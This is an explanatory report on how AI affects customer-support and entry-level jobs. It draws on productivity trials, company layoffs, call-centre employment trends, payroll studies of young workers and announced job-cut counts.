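If AI settles the simplest 500 of 1,000 queries, the agents' work falls by only 24%, from 10,600 minutes to 8,100. The remaining queries are harder and take an average of 16.2 minutes, compared with 10.6 for all 1,000. A manager who dismissed half the agents because AI had taken half the queries would be badly short of staff.

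Older chatbots and phone menus already handled many of the simplest queries before generative AI arrived. Ashish Nagar, who runs the support software company Level AI, says in Carey (2026), *AI Is No Longer Just Assisting Agents*, that "the easy stuff was already automated; new capabilities just do it better."

### An assistant for human agents

*Generative AI at Work* (2024), by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, is the best-known study of AI in support. It followed 5,172 agents, most of them in the Philippines, who gave technical help by chat to small American businesses on behalf of a large software company. Chats averaged about 40 minutes, and agents spent most of that time working out what was wrong.

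The AI tool read each chat and suggested replies and technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. Its developers trained it on the company's past chats and gave extra weight to the best agents' chats, so it could pass on habits that those agents might not have been able to explain.

The company introduced the tool mainly in the autumn of 2020 and the following winter. Members of the same team got access at different times because every agent needed a three-hour training session, only two people ran the sessions, and the budget was limited. The average share of a team with the tool rose from 5% in October 2020 to 70% in January 2021. The researchers could therefore use difference-in-differences to compare agents who already had the tool with those who did not.

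Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the tool raised the number of chats agents resolved per hour by 0.3, or 15%, after allowing for differences between agents and for their growing experience. A simple comparison would have exaggerated the effect because agents who got the tool had already been resolving 2.0 chats an hour, compared with 1.7 for those who never got it. With the tool, agents finished each chat almost four minutes sooner and handled more chats at once. Customers were about as satisfied as before.

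The gains varied widely between agents. The least skilled fifth resolved 36% more chats an hour, while the most skilled fifth did not become significantly more productive and solved slightly fewer of their customers' problems. New agents gained the most, and those with two months' experience and the tool did as well as agents with more than six months' experience and no tool.

When software failures made the tool unavailable, agents who had used it for a few months still finished chats faster than they had before they got it, which suggests that they had learned from its recommendations. Failures were rare, so the size of this effect is uncertain. Newer agents with the tool were also less likely to quit.

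If the number of queries stays the same, a 15% gain lets 87 agents do the work of 100. Brynjolfsson and colleagues could not tell whether the company employed fewer people, and they noted that it might hire more beginners because they became useful sooner. Across the United States, young workers in occupations exposed to AI have since done worse than others, so larger gains for novices have not obviously protected junior jobs.

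The tool was built on GPT-3, which is several generations old, but newer assistants don't seem to have changed the pattern much. In the trial by Ni and colleagues, Alibaba randomly chose which Taobao agents could use an assistant built on its own Qwen models. The assistant shortened chats and raised customers' ratings, but customers were just as likely to return with the same problem within three days. The weakest agents improved most. The best fifth received lower ratings and more repeat contacts, apparently because they spent longer away from each chat while handling others.

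### When the AI answers by itself

Autonomous AI systems can handle customer conversations themselves instead of just making each worker faster. Alibaba tested one on Taobao in August 2024, in a trial with 647 workers and about 680,000 chats (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026, *Agentic AI and Human-in-the-Loop Interventions*). In the treatment group, the AI answered customers and carried out the steps to solve their problems, while a worker supervised and took over if necessary. Workers in the control group answered everything themselves.

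Alibaba let the AI attempt only standardised queries, which made up 5.8% of the chats. It finished 35% of those it attempted without human help, or roughly 2% of all chats. The researchers compared its chats with similar ones that people had handled alone:

| How the AI's chat went | Share of AI chats | Change in length | Change in rating (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The AI finished alone | 35% | −65% | −0.86 |
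| Software found the problem too hard for the AI, and a worker took over | 44% | +19% | no clear change |
| Software detected an unhappy customer, and a worker took over | 9% | +41% | −0.93 |
| The worker stepped in without being prompted | 12% | +10% | −0.52 |

When the AI finished a chat alone, customers were no more likely to come back with the same problem than after a human chat. This suggests that it solved problems about as often as people did, though customers liked its help less. When the AI failed, the chat took longer than if a person had handled it from the start. Workers who took over after a customer became frustrated also made less effort, perhaps because they thought it was too late to satisfy the customer.

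Workers supervising the AI had more attention left for their other chats, so those chats became slightly shorter and received slightly better ratings. Across all chats, average length fell by 3.2%. Alibaba saved no wages on the chats its AI finished, because it still paid the supervising worker for each one. But it evidently thought the system worked well enough to give it to all workers the day after the trial ended.

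Companies now report much higher figures. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia said in May 2026 that its chat system resolved almost nine in ten conversations without an agent, according to Carey. This figure is not directly comparable with Alibaba's 2%. A bank can count every conversation that ends without an agent, including simple ones that an older chatbot would have settled and possibly some in which the customer gave up. At Taobao, an older chatbot had already filtered out many easy queries before a chat reached a worker. Rennyson, in *Before you cut your contact center workforce for AI agents*, calls the share of queries that never reach a person the easiest measure to improve and the most misleading. He has an interest in this claim because he works for SuccessKPI, which sells software for checking the quality of support.

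AI has improved a great deal since Alibaba's trial, but customer support remains difficult for it. *CRM-Agent-Bench* (2026) tested sixteen AI systems on 555 tasks that required them to use business software. On average, they completed 56% of the customer support tasks, and the best system completed 68%. The next hardest area was travel, where the average was 77%.

In a regulated industry, getting the right result may not be enough. *CXBench* (2026) also checks whether the AI followed the required procedure. In one insurance task, it must read a summary of the policy before checking whether the caller has authority to report a claim. In banking, seven models reached the correct outcome 94% of the time, but reached it and followed the whole procedure only 6% of the time. The highest rate for both together was 26%, in telecoms and utilities. Human agents skip steps too, and a test of AI models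 can't show who skips more. Still, a bank that has to prove to its regulator that it followed the rules has a reason to keep people on these queries.

Connecting AI to a company's older systems can also take longer than building it. A chatbot that can explain the refund policy is of little use if it can't reach the database that issues refunds. Nagar summed this up as "It's the API, not the AI". An API is the connection that lets one program use another.

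### What companies did

Some large companies have cut support staff and given AI as a reason. In September 2025, Marc Benioff, chief executive of the software company Salesforce, said it had cut 4,000 customer service roles. The remaining 5,000 workers would share the job with AI agents, according to *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026). The cut was about 44%, but Salesforce sells AI agents to other companies, so the announcement also promoted its own product.

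In July 2026 Uber cut 10% of the team responsible for customer support. A spokesperson said the company wanted to simplify its operations and "continue to embrace AI", but did not attribute all the job losses to AI. Microsoft's support workforce, including contractors, has reportedly fallen from about 50,000 to 40,000 in recent years as the company automated more of the work.

The Commonwealth Bank reduced its contract with an outsourcing company in Johannesburg, and hundreds of contractors lost their jobs as a result. It also added more than 140 roles in its Australian contact centres over six months. Someone who looked only at its Australian staff would see the hiring but not the job losses.

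People can easily blame AI for job cuts it didn't cause. Hyatt uses AI to change reservations and send receipts, and in 2025 the hotel group cut 30% of its own support staff in the Americas. A spokesperson said the cut had nothing to do with AI.

Other companies changed their minds. In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled two-thirds of its service chats in its first month, which it described as the work of 700 full-time agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that the company had focused too much on cost and that quality had suffered. Klarna began recruiting people again but kept the assistant.

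In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank announced that it would cut 45 call centre jobs because a new voice bot had reduced the number of calls. The workers' union replied that calls were rising and that the bank was offering staff overtime to answer them. In August the bank withdrew the cuts and apologised.

### Cuts made in anticipation

A company can cut jobs before AI is able to do the work, because it expects AI to do it later. These losses still count as displacement, and the lag at that company would be negative.

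A hypothetical support centre has 100 agents, each of whom can finish six queries an hour. Customers send 540 an hour, so the agents are busy 90% of the time. The manager expects a new AI system to handle 20% of the queries and dismisses 20 agents in advance. The system handles only the easiest 8%, and the remaining queries take 5% longer on average.

About 497 queries an hour still need a person, but the 80 agents can finish only 457. The queue grows by 40 customers an hour, and after an eight-hour day more than 300 are waiting. For agents to be busy 90% of the time again, the company would have to rehire 17 of the 20 people it dismissed.

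Managers may cut early anyway because hiring is an investment. In the study of 5,172 agents, those without the AI tool took eight to ten months to reach full speed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite industry estimates that replacing an American agent costs $10,000 to $20,000. A manager can start hiring again if AI falls short. If she expects it to take over the work within a year, she has little reason to spend that much on a new recruit, even if AI can't do the job yet.

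Companies may also cut jobs early because senior managers who have paid for an AI system want savings from it, and announcing job cuts is faster than getting the system to work. This makes it hard to tell cuts made in expectation of AI from ordinary cuts that a company blames on AI. Rehiring doesn't show which kind of cut it was, because the company may have overestimated AI or its business may have recovered.

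### What support managers told Gartner

Gartner, a technology consultancy, surveyed 321 customer service leaders worldwide in September and October 2025. It published results in two press releases that appear to draw on the same survey.

| What the leaders reported | Share |
|---|---|
| Had already reduced the number of agents because of AI | 20% |
| Had made, or planned, layoffs because of AI by the end of March 2027 | 31% |
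| Were reducing the number of agents gradually, through attrition | 63% |
| Were adding new tasks to agents' jobs | 85% |
| Were under pressure to change their workforce | 80% |

The first figure comes from Gartner's *Half of Companies That Cut Customer Service Staff Due to AI* (February 2026), and the others from Gartner's *85% of Service and Support Leaders are Expanding Human Agent Responsibilities* (April 2026). Any leader who had made layoffs because of AI should also be among the 20%. At least 11% of the leaders, or about 35 people, must therefore have been planning layoffs they had not yet made.

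The 63% is harder to reconcile with the 20%, especially since most leaders also said their headcount was steady. Some companies may have only just begun to leave vacancies unfilled, and others may have been shrinking for reasons unrelated to AI. Attrition is an easy way to cut support staff because roughly half of agents leave after a year, according to the McKinsey estimate in Value The Markets' *AI shakes up the call center industry*.

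The survey's 20% is a share of companies, and those companies could account for a much larger share of the jobs. Rennyson describes SuccessKPI's analysis of more than 400 of its customers' contact centres, which found that a handful of the largest consumer companies accounted for most of the cuts planned for the coming year. Telecoms, cable and technology companies were shrinking their centres, while healthcare, delivery and government bodies were expanding theirs. Most medium-sized centres were stable or growing.

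Separately from its survey findings, Gartner predicted in the February release that by 2027 half of the companies that had attributed job cuts to AI would rehire people to do similar work under different job titles. The new titles would make this forecast difficult to check. Forecasts of the size of the losses vary widely. Nagar expects support employment to fall by 10% to 30% over five to ten years, while the consultancy Forrester, according to Rennyson, projects that automation could remove close to half of today's jobs by 2030.

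### Fewer call centre jobs worldwide, more in the Philippines

*After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026 by Revelio Labs, which sells workforce data, puts the number of call centre workers worldwide 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Employment was lower than a year earlier in only the last eight of Revelio's 70 quarterly readings since 2009. The most recent fall was the steepest, and the decline began in high-income countries.

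But the Philippine contact centre industry grew from 1.62 million workers in 2024 to 1.68 million in 2025, according to its trade association, which expects 1.73 million in 2026 (Quiambao, *PH contact center sector grows to 1.68 million workers despite AI expansion*, 2026).

Both can be right because companies move work between countries. In the United States, the number of customer service representatives fell 3.7%, from 2,859,000 in 2023 to 2,753,000, according to the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2026). Philippine workers cost much less to employ, and about three-quarters of the country's contact centre clients are American, according to a World Bank study reported in Manila Bulletin's *AI threatens call center jobs despite Philippines global success* (2025).

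Offshoring can't explain the worldwide fall, though, because replacing 100 workers in Ohio with 100 in Manila leaves the global total unchanged. The timing suggests AI is a cause. In middle-income countries, call centre employment moved in step with other office jobs until ChatGPT's release, but has since stalled or declined while the other jobs kept growing. This comparison resembles a difference-in-differences design, but it can't separate AI from other changes that affected only call centres, such as better apps that let customers solve problems themselves.

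AI may also encourage offshoring. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that their tool improved the English of agents abroad. If that makes American companies more willing to hire in Manila, American agents could lose jobs because of AI even though it does none of their work.

The two counts also cover different jobs. The Philippine figure includes business process management, which can mean back-office work such as handling insurance claims, so the total could grow even if fewer people answered phones. In addition, a trade association has an interest in reporting growth.

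#### Do cheaper calls mean more calls?

Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment company Apollo, thinks AI is increasing the demand for call centre work. He cites call centre employment in the Philippines, which nearly doubled between 2016 and 2025, to about 2 million. In his view, companies buy more support when each conversation costs less, an example of the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

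The evidence for this is weak. Most of those ten years came before ChatGPT, and the total of 2 million seems to cover the whole outsourcing industry. Slok also cites the fall in Philippine unemployment from 9% in 2021 to about 4%, but 2021 was a pandemic year.

More demand would help workers only if the extra queries reached them. If an AI assistant makes agents 15% faster, a 15% rise in queries keeps everyone employed, but if an autonomous system answers the extra queries, they create almost no work for people. *Where will call center workers go* puts the cost of a call at $2 to $10 with a human and predicts it will fall to pennies with AI. It also argues that the number of calls is more or less fixed, since people mostly call when something has gone wrong. But volumes have been rising at many centres, which is one reason their headcount has held steady, though nobody has shown that cheaper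 AI caused the rise.

#### How outsourcing contracts slow the change

Outsourcing companies employ many support workers, and how clients pay these companies affects how fast the companies automate. If a client pays for each hour an agent works, an outsourcer whose AI saves a fifth of the hours loses a fifth of its revenue from that client. If the client pays for each resolved query, the outsourcer keeps the saving until a competitor undercuts it. Nearshore Americas' *The Philippine Paradox* reports that clients are increasingly paying for results instead of hours, which gives outsourcers a new reason to employ fewer people.

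Lost contracts can remove many jobs at once. The outsourcer TTEC allegedly placed at least 1,500 Philippine workers on "floating status" across several sites, and former employees blamed the loss of its contract with the American phone company Verizon. Philippine law lets employers suspend workers this way for up to six months without dismissing them, so some may still appear in employment figures. Outsiders can't easily tell whether a client left because of AI, a cheaper rival or poor service.

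Growth in Philippine outsourcing is also slowing. In 2022 the industry's main association set a target of 2.5 million workers by 2028. In July 2026 it lowered the target to between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. The low end would be a fall from 1.9 million in 2025. The industry expects revenue to grow by 5.3% and employment by 3.6% in 2026, compared with 9.2% and 8.2% in 2023, so it expects to add fewer workers for each extra dollar of revenue.

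The lower target alone is not good evidence of an AI shock, as the economist J.C. Punongbayan argues in The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026). The old target would have required growth of about 9.6% a year from 2025, far above the 3.7% the industry achieved that year. The top of the new range requires about 4%.

#### Rules on reaching a person

Some customers want to speak to a person, and governments are beginning to protect that option. Since June 2026, EU rules have let people who buy financial services online ask for a human when a company uses a chatbot to explain the product. In the United States, the proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act would let callers ask for a US-based agent. Such rules oblige a company to keep some staff, but it could keep only a few if most customers are content with the AI, or if it makes those who ask for a person wait a long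 time.

The American bill would affect the Philippines more than it would affect AI, because its main purpose is to discourage companies from moving call centres abroad. The Federal Communications Commission has made similar proposals. Punongbayan warns that clients may postpone expansion in the Philippines before any of these rules take effect. In the industry's totals, jobs not created for this reason would look the same as jobs not created because companies expected AI to do the work.

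## How job losses first appear in the statistics

A company that needs fewer workers can lay some off or leave jobs empty when people quit or retire. Leaving jobs empty is usually easier, because the company pays no severance and has nothing to announce. Jobs lost to AI therefore tend to show up as a fall in hiring before they show up as layoffs.

### How long attrition takes

Suppose AI lets a firm of 100 people do the same work with 80. If 30 people leave each year, the firm reaches 80 in eight months without laying anyone off. If only five leave each year, it takes four years. Either way, the firm stops hiring on the first day, but after three months it has lost only seven or eight people in the first case and about one in the second.

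Waiting for surplus staff to leave costs a firm much more when few people leave. The surplus shrinks steadily from 20 people to none, so the firm pays for an average of ten people it doesn't need. That comes to 40 years of unneeded salary if it takes four years, compared with fewer than seven if it takes eight months. Layoffs are therefore more likely in firms that people rarely leave.

A hiring freeze mostly hurts people looking for their first job. In *Looking for the Ladder* (2026), Zanna Iscenko and Fabien Curto Millet, two economists at Google, illustrate this with an imaginary occupation that has equal numbers of workers at every age from 22 to 65. For a year, employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. At the end of the year there are no 22-year-olds, so the group aged 22 to 25 is a quarter smaller. Every other age group is the same size, because younger workers have replaced those who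 aged out. If the 65-year-olds retire, the whole occupation has shrunk by only about 2% (1 ÷ 44).

Employment of the youngest workers is a sensitive early sign of a hiring freeze, but it falls the same way whatever caused the freeze.

### Payroll records to June 2026

In *Canaries in the Coal Mine*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) looked for this sign in records from ADP, which runs payrolls for American firms with more than 26 million workers. They first published the study in August 2025 and extended it to June 2026 a year later. They kept only firms that appeared in the records every month from January 2021 (a balanced panel), so that the totals would not change whenever ADP gained or lost a client. These firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees each month. The researchers ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

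The study found no economy-wide loss of jobs. Between November 2022, when ChatGPT came out, and June 2026, employment in the panel grew by about 6% overall and by about 4% in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI.

Workers aged 22 to 25 did worse. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three, so the exposed occupations employed 19% fewer of these workers than if they had kept pace with the rest.

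The same calculation gives a shortfall of 15% for July 2025. Earlier editions of the study gave headline figures of 13% and 16%, but those figures came from a statistical model that allowed for changes at each firm, so they are not comparable with the 19%.

Such a loss hardly affects total employment. Workers aged 22 to 25 made up 7.4% of employment in November 2022, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Canaries dashboard*, which updates the study every month with a similar sample. About 57% of them worked in the two most exposed groups, so an 11% fall in employment among these workers removes less than half a per cent of all jobs (0.074 × 0.57 × 0.11).

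The gap came from hiring, which slowed almost everywhere but slowed more for young people in exposed occupations. Since 2022, young workers have become less likely to leave or lose their jobs, and the decline was at least as large in the most exposed occupations as in the least exposed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mention a possible exception in California, where unemployment insurance claims suggest college-educated workers in exposed jobs have been laid off more often.

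The losses also depended on how people used AI. Anthropic's usage data distinguish between conversations in which people hand Claude a whole task, so that AI substitutes for the worker, and those in which they work on it with Claude, so that AI complements the worker. Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment growth was about 10 percentage points lower for each standard deviation increase in substituting use (a standard deviation is a typical distance from the average). The difference was under 4 points for those aged 26 to 30 and less than 1 point for those over 40. Where people used AI more as a complement, young workers had no measurable job losses, and employment of workers aged 41 to 49 grew about 2 points faster.

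Brynjolfsson and colleagues suggest that AI more easily replaces knowledge learned from textbooks than knowledge gained from experience. New graduates have mostly textbook knowledge. But the data can't separate this explanation from other causes that affect educated workers in general.

Pay hardly changed. Base salaries followed similar trends in more and less exposed occupations, and starting pay for young recruits showed no clear relationship with exposure. The records leave out bonuses, overtime, commissions and shares, which matter most in many of the highly paid exposed jobs.

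*The Impact of AI on the U.S. Labor Market* (Edlich and Slok, 2026), a paper from the investment company Apollo, found the opposite pattern. It compared 321 occupations between 2015 and 2025 and estimated that real wage growth fell by 6.7% after 2023 in the occupations where people used Claude most, with no detectable effect on employment. The slowdown was largest among low-paid workers, whose wages had risen unusually fast just after the pandemic, so part of it may be a return to normal. The comparison also combines all ages, which would hide a fall in hiring that affected only young workers.

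### Other explanations for the gap

Brynjolfsson and colleagues caution that their findings are not causal estimates, and critics have proposed several other causes.

Occupations exposed to AI were already on a different path before ChatGPT. Many of these jobs can be done from home, and they did unusually well in the pandemic. Between 2018–2019 and mid-2020, young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations rose about 13 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. It has since fallen by about 30 points on the same measure. The first 13 points of that fall reversed the pandemic gain by November 2022. The other 17 came later, so the end of the pandemic boom can't easily explain them.

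Iscenko and Curto Millet blame interest rates. Job postings in the most exposed occupations peaked in March and April 2022, just as the US Federal Reserve began its fastest rate rises in four decades. About 38% of workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations are in information, finance or professional services, compared with less than 2% in the least exposed fifth. Iscenko and Curto Millet consider these industries especially sensitive to borrowing costs. Postings for junior and senior jobs fell at about the same pace, which suggests a general hiring freeze. Such a freeze would shrink the youngest group most, as in their hypothetical occupation.

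They also argue that jobs for young software engineers and customer service workers fell too early for AI to explain the decline. Nearly half of it had happened by June 2023, but OpenAI did not release ChatGPT Enterprise, its version for large companies, until that August. Few companies could have reorganised their work around a chatbot in the six months after ChatGPT's first release.

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, partly accepted the point about timing. When they allowed for changes at each firm, the decline in exposed jobs became statistically significant only in 2024, and they attributed the earlier losses at least partly to other causes. If AI caused the later decline, that decline came more than a year after ChatGPT's release, which fits better with how slowly firms reorganise.

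They did not accept that interest rates explain the gap. Occupations more exposed to AI are on average less sensitive to interest rates, since the most sensitive include construction jobs, which are less exposed to AI. The gap also kept widening after rates peaked. But their measure of sensitivity uses data from before 2020 and does not distinguish young workers from older ones, so it could miss some of the effect of the 2022 rate rises on office jobs.

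They tested the interest-rate explanation and others by comparing occupations that were similar in other respects. The table shows, in percentage points, how far young workers' employment growth in the most exposed fifth of occupations lagged growth in the least exposed fifth. One column uses firms with records since 2018, and the other uses firms with records since 2021.

| What the comparison allows for | Firms since 2018 | Firms since 2021 |
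|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 17.9 | 19.3 |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 17.8 | 17.4 |
| Remote work | 15.2 | 18.5 |
| Share of workers with a degree | 9.1 | 5.9 |
| All three | 8.0 | 5.1 |

Allowing for education cuts the gap by half or more, and in most of these comparisons what remains could be due to chance. Something other than AI may have hurt educated young people, such as the disruption of their schooling in the pandemic. Or AI may mostly replace the skills that people learn at college, in which case allowing for education removes part of AI's own effect. These explanations are hard to separate because no occupation in the least exposed fifth has more than 35% graduates. But education can't be the whole explanation, because among occupations with few graduates, the most exposed also lost young workers while the least exposed grew.

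Researchers also disagree about the role of remote work, which may discourage firms from hiring beginners because they are harder to train at a distance. Lambert and Schindler found that remote work accounted for much of the link between AI and junior hiring, but they used online profiles and job postings instead of payroll records.

Official household data show a much weaker pattern. Between 2022 and 2024, young workers in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell 13.2 points behind the least exposed fifth in the ADP records, but only 2.2 points behind in the American Community Survey, a large government survey, a result consistent with no gap. The gaps in the two sources are similar in professional, information and financial services, at 23.1 and 21.3 points. The results differ most in education, health and public administration, where young people in exposed jobs lost ground in the ADP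 records and gained a lot in the survey.

Some of the difference may come from changes in how the Census Bureau weights the survey's answers. ADP's sample also has too many large firms and AI-exposed jobs to represent the country, and it leaves out new firms that may have hired some of the missing young workers. The 19% figure is good evidence about the firms in the sample but probably overstates the national gap.

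Comparisons between employers might identify AI's role better, but their results conflict. In Denmark, early-career jobs declined no faster in workplaces that encouraged chatbots than in others. In the United States, Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted AI compared with firms that did not, according to Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *AI Economic Indicators* (2026). Firms choose whether to adopt AI, so those that did may already have planned to hire fewer beginners.

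### Results published since August 2026

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, studied American graduates using the official monthly household survey up to August 2026. They focused on summer, when unemployment among recent graduates is highest, and thought 2026 might be the first year in which enough workplaces used AI for an effect to be visible. Recent graduates' unemployment did not rise significantly compared with earlier summers, with older graduates or with young people without degrees. Including people who wanted a job but did not meet the official definition of unemployment added nearly two percentage points to the rate but did not change the result.

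*Graduating into Disruption* (2026), a US Census Bureau working paper, reports that among graduates in the subjects most exposed to AI, initial employment fell by 5 percentage points and earnings fell by 13%, partly because more of them went into lower-paying sectors.

Both results can be true. If a fifth of all graduates studied the most exposed subjects, a 5-point fall in their employment rate would lower the rate for all graduates by only one point, which a household survey could easily miss. A software graduate who takes a job in a shop also counts as employed, even though she earns much less than she expected.

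Bergeaud, Bertheau and colleagues report in *Generative AI*, an October 2026 Banque de France article, that permanent hires of young people in France have fallen more since late 2022 in occupations exposed to AI. Fewer contracts have ended too, and total employment at firms that used AI intensively did not differ significantly from that at other firms. As in the United States, employers hired fewer young people without noticeably cutting staff, although these findings don't establish that AI was the reason.

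### What employment figures leave out

American employers cut 6,000 jobs in November 2026, when economists had expected them to add about 90,000, according to PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026). The unemployment rate still fell to 4%, because the labour force shrank by 178,000 people (both figures are from Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November*, 2026). People who stop looking for work no longer count as unemployed. The economist Dean Baker told Xinhua that with almost no net immigration, the recent average of 47,000 new jobs a month was enough to keep unemployment from rising.

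Neither job growth nor the unemployment rate is a good measure of AI's effect on jobs. Job growth can slow because fewer people are available to work, and unemployment can stay low while graduates struggle to find the jobs they trained for. The monthly figures are also provisional. The same report lowered the job totals for September and October by 78,000, which is more than the average monthly gain in 2026.

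Freelancers are largely missing from the payroll count, which covers jobs with employers. Household surveys include them, but the American one counts anyone who did at least an hour of paid work in the survey week as employed. An illustrator who loses half her commissions still counts as employed, as does a translator whose rate per word has halved.

Employment counts based on job titles can miss changes in work and pay, or show job losses when nobody has left. Suppose an insurance company has 50 claims assistants who used to write letters to customers and now check letters that AI has written. If they keep their title but the company pays them less, an occupational count still shows 50 claims assistants. If the company changes their title to "AI reviewer", the count may show 50 jobs lost. About 30% of the ADP records had no job title, so Brynjolfsson and colleagues used the same worker's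 title from another month where they could.

Sampling error can also hide small losses. Suppose a survey interviews 60,000 workers and finds 300 graphic designers. A second survey of another 60,000 workers the next year could easily find anywhere between 250 and 350 designers by chance, even if the true number had not changed. A real loss of 5% would remove only about 15 designers from the sample. The survey would need to be much larger, or the loss would have to continue for several years, before anyone could be confident it had happened.

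Payroll records avoid most of this problem because they cover millions of people, but a balanced panel of those records leaves out firms that open or close during the period studied. If AI helped a new company with ten staff take business from an old one with 100, and the old one closed, the panel would miss all the lost jobs.

### Layoffs that employers attribute to AI

Counts of announced job cuts come out sooner than most research and attract more attention. The best-known American count comes from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, a firm that helps laid-off workers find new jobs. *Challenger Report* (Blumenfeld, 2026) lists 692,510 announced cuts between January and November 2026. According to CFi.CN's *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), employers gave AI as the reason for 142,393 of them, or 21%. That is 160% more than a year earlier.

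The monthly numbers are very uneven. Combining them with the January to July figure in Human Resources Director's *AI blamed for 112,713 job cuts* (2026) shows how much:

| Period in 2026 | Cuts attributed to AI | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| January to July | 112,713 | 16,100 |
| August to October | 8,688 | 2,900 |
| November | 20,992 | 20,992 |

CME Group (2026) reports that May alone accounted for 38,579 of the announced job cuts attributed to AI. The fall in August and rise in November did not reflect changes in AI's abilities. A few large companies can change the monthly total by announcing their plans, so one month's total is a poor measure of how fast AI is replacing workers.

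Employers give the reasons for the job cuts they announce, and nobody checks those reasons independently. A rise in the share attributed to AI could therefore mean that AI is replacing more people, or that it has become a more acceptable explanation.

Total announced job cuts were 41% lower than in the first eleven months of 2025, which is some evidence against a general wave of layoffs. But more than half of that drop came from government employers, which had made unusually large cuts the year before, so private companies' cuts fell by much less. Technology companies announced 16% more cuts than in 2025.

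More kinds of companies may also be blaming AI for layoffs. Andy Challenger, an executive at the firm, said that consumer goods makers and insurers, as well as technology companies, were now citing AI (Inland News Today, *November layoffs highest in years, report says*, 2026). This would be an important sign if it continued, but the evidence covers only one month of announcements.

The count also leaves out companies that stop hiring, clients that stop commissioning freelancers, and many small firms that never announce their layoffs. Even if employers always gave accurate reasons, it would measure only announced layoffs, a form of displacement that tends to come late.

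A survey of workers suggests far more job losses from AI than Challenger has counted. *AI and the Jobs Never Posted* (SmarterArticles, 2026) describes a YouGov survey of 1,250 American workers, commissioned by the sociologist Jeffrey Dixon in the summer of 2026. About 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023. If the same were true of all 160 million or so American workers, nearly five million jobs would have been lost, more than twenty times the 214,218 cuts that Challenger has attributed to AI since 2023.

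The survey result is uncertain because only about 38 people said yes, and a couple of dozen careless answers or wrong guesses could account for most of them. Three times as many people said that AI had helped them get a promotion. Workers often don't know why they lost a job, and people who were never hired have no lost job to report.

An announced cut may also take years, and may not involve layoffs. In November, Procter & Gamble announced plans to reduce its product-supply workforce by 20% to 30% by 2030. If 5% of those workers leave each year and the company doesn't replace them, it could reach 20% without dismissing anyone.

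## What the delays imply for forecasts of AI's effects

A forecast that AI will take over a job by some year combines three guesses: when an adequate product will arrive, how long after that workers will start to lose pay or jobs, and how much they will lose in the end. Suppose two analysts expect AI to halve the number of bookkeepers by 2032. One thinks an adequate product will arrive in 2031 and firms will switch within a year. The other thinks one arrived in 2026 and firms need six years to switch. If an excellent product comes out in 2027, the first analyst should bring her date forward by four years, but the second has little reason to change his.

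Both could also be right about the dates but wrong that bookkeepers will lose work. Cheaper bookkeeping might attract enough small firms that now do without it to keep all the bookkeepers in work.

### The four markets side by side

Translation has two rows here because freelancers and employees lost work at very different speeds.

| Market | Adequate product | First measured effect | Size | Main brake |
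|---|---|---|---|---|
| Translation jobs | About 2006 for the gist of a text, 2016 for drafts | Slower job growth from about 2010 | About 28,000 missing US jobs by 2023 | Errors that only a careful second reader finds |
| Translation on freelance platforms | November 2022 (ChatGPT) | Within a year | Translation earnings down 29.7% relative to similar freelancers | Very little |
| Commissioned illustration | July 2022 | Within four months | Design postings down 13% relative to manual work, and 17% after a year | Clients who want human work, and publishers' copyright rules |
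| Stock images | July 2022 | Falling sales since at least 2023, partly because of AI | About 10% of stock use replaced by 2025 | Unrealistic pictures, subscriptions, legal caution |
| Customer support | Assistants from 2020, systems that answer alone from about 2024 | Worldwide jobs peaked in December 2023 | 5.3% below the peak by October 2026 | Hard queries and old software |

These effects can't be ranked by size, because missing jobs, lost postings and replaced pictures are different quantities. The call centre figure also includes losses that AI may not have caused, and it is unclear when to start counting the lag. The lag is about three years if it starts in 2020, when one software company gave its human agents an AI assistant. But if the starting point is the arrival in 2024 of systems that answered customers without a human agent, employment peaked slightly before it, which could happen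 if managers cut jobs in anticipation.

Work disappeared fastest where buyers paid for one piece at a time, could tolerate mistakes and did not have to reorganise anything. Two comparisons in the table support this best because each holds the technology constant. ChatGPT cut freelance translators' earnings within a year, but many agencies kept their translators and paid them less. Illustrators lost commissions to image generators within months, but more than three years later most stock customers were still paying for photographs.

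These four markets aren't enough to determine which of the three features matters most, because the features mostly appear together. Illustration has all three, and a bank's support line has none. Separating their effects would require a market with some of the features but not others, such as a trade with one-off purchases and no room for error.

The four markets are also an unrepresentative sample, because a trade can enter a table like this only after somebody has measured a loss. Suppose adequate products reached ten trades in 2022. Four lost work after one, one, two and three years, an average lag of 1.75 years. The other six have lost nothing after four years. The average for all ten is at least 3.1 years, and that minimum rises with every year the six go without losses. A forecaster who learns only from trades that have already lost work will expect the next losses too soon.

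### How earlier forecasts turned out

In *The Future of Employment* (2013), Frey and Osborne rated 702 occupations and put 47% of American jobs at high risk of automation, perhaps within a decade or two. More than a decade later, the United States has more jobs than it had then. They had estimated what computers might become able to do and did not predict how many jobs would be lost. By the definitions used here, the 47% measured exposure, though many readers took it for displacement.

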